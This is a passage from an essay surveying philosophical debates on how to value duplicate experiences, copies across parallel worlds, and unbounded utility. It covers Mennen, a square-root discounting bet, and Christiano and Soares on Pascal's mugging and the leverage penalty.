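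Mennen takes a middle position, in which an experience is worth gradually less the more it resembles others. Suppose you can save either Alice or Bob, and you learn that an exact copy of Alice is safely on her way to a distant planet. He counts this in favour of saving Bob, because one Alice will survive whichever you choose, whereas Bob will survive only if you save him. But he doesn't think repeats are worth nothing. If many worlds is true, treating them as worthless would seem to make it fine to arrange your own death in most branches as long as you survived in one, which even firm believers in many worlds think is a terrible idea. He also sees no sharp line between the same experience and a different one, since a chain of imperceptible changes can connect two that are nothing alike.

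Mennen's main argument is that identical copies can't have separate preferences. If two copies think the same thoughts and make the same choices, we can't say that each cares only about itself, because they would then want different things. One critic replies that if you copy someone who is pointing at himself, you get two people, each pointing at himself rather than at both. The same critic is torn, because running a perfect experience repeatedly on a computer seems pointless, but a pig on a factory farm doesn't suffer less because the next pig feels the same. The pig is the harder case for Mennen, because his rule would make relieving its pain less urgent the more pigs there were in the same condition.

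### Copies and probabilities

*(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling* describes how reducing the value of repeats has an awkward consequence for ordinary gambles. It starts from cases like Mennen's. If God rewinds a universe with no randomness and watches your worst ten minutes again, it doesn't seem to harm you further. If a transporter copies you and destroys the original within a hundredth of a nanosecond, that seems fine, but it seems worse if the original lives for another day first. These cases suggest that the value of similar lives grows more slowly than their number.

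Now suppose a bet gains you a dollar in 99 of 100 parallel worlds and loses you $20 in the remaining one. By ordinary expected value you should take it, because it gains you an average of 79 cents. But the 99 winners can be as alike as you please, for instance if the die that separates them is locked in a box. If similar people count for less, the winners no longer count for 99 times as much as the loser. Under a square-root rule they count for about 10 times as much, so their gain counts as about 10 against the loser's loss of 20, and you should refuse the bet.

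The essay lists three options: give up expected utility, deny that probabilities and numbers of copies are interchangeable, or let value grow in proportion to the number of copies after all. It reluctantly accepts the last, and its author says he is ready to have his brain divided among a trillion nearly identical robots.

Denying that probabilities and weights are interchangeable seems better than the essay allows. The law of large numbers relates an event's probability to how often it happens over many trials, but it doesn't imply that many people who exist together are worth the same as a high probability of one person. If the bet depends on a digit of pi, there are no 99 winning copies to discount, and the agent can use ordinary probabilities. The conflict arises only if all the possibilities exist, but in a Level IV multiverse, or under many worlds, that is true of most gambles people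 face. An agent who discounts repeats there has to keep probabilities and weights separate and accept strange advice about dice.

### Is there a best possible multiverse?

Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, discussed Christiano's impossibility results with him. Like some of Christiano's other critics, Soares objects mainly to the infinitely many prizes. He also offers several guesses about what might have gone wrong, but commits to none.

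One possibility is that utility has a maximum, set by the best possible arrangement of the entire mathematical multiverse. More copies of a good life might always be better, but the multiverse may be able to support only so many. Another is that we shouldn't compare multiverses. If only one exists, its value may be a single number, and alternatives to it may not make sense. Utility functions would then be useful for small questions, such as whether the shop has milk, but would fail for large ones. Soares also wonders whether an agent that has to be part of the world it reasons about would find enormous gambles less likely than their short descriptions suggest, or whether we should stop treating extremely large numbers as meaningful.

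The sum would converge if there were limits on both how good and how bad things could get. But unless we know how the upper limit compares with the value of a single life, we can't tell whether a 10⁻³⁰¹ chance of approaching it is worth five dollars. It is also unclear what it could mean to arrange the multiverse if its structures never change.

Christiano thinks value is almost independent of size when we compare reasonably large universes, but close to proportional to size within any one of them. He might care twice as much about a universe of 10³⁰ people as about an equally simple one of 10²⁰, or only 1.000001 times as much, but certainly not 10¹⁰ times as much. Each person in the larger universe therefore counts for less, much as under the division rule. He doesn't favour counting only distinct experiences, which he thinks has crazy consequences of its own. He thinks there is about an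 even chance that no satisfying solution exists for those who insist that every universe has a bigger one that dwarfs it in importance.

He also rejects the leverage penalty as a way to save unbounded value. If one decision can affect 3↑↑↑3 people, there can also be 3↑↑↑3 people whose decisions about whether to eat a sandwich are all correlated. None of them is in a special position, so there is nothing to penalise, but the stakes are just as large. Soares suggests not worrying about 3↑↑↑3 future people until we have the kind of evidence for them that we now have for 10⁵⁰. Christiano answers that someone who could be convinced by such evidence isn't applying a leverage penalty.

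Finally, he says that some universes with 3↑↑↑3 people seem to him only about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than our own. He would be very surprised if every reasonable person had to put their probability at 1 in 3↑↑↑3 or lower. He has heard people argue that we should be confident the world is gigantic, but never that we should be perfectly confident it isn't. If his estimate is reasonable, the expected number of people diverges before any mugger appears. Soares says this shifts his view a little, though he is still more comfortable giving probabilities to the milk than to whole mathematical universes.
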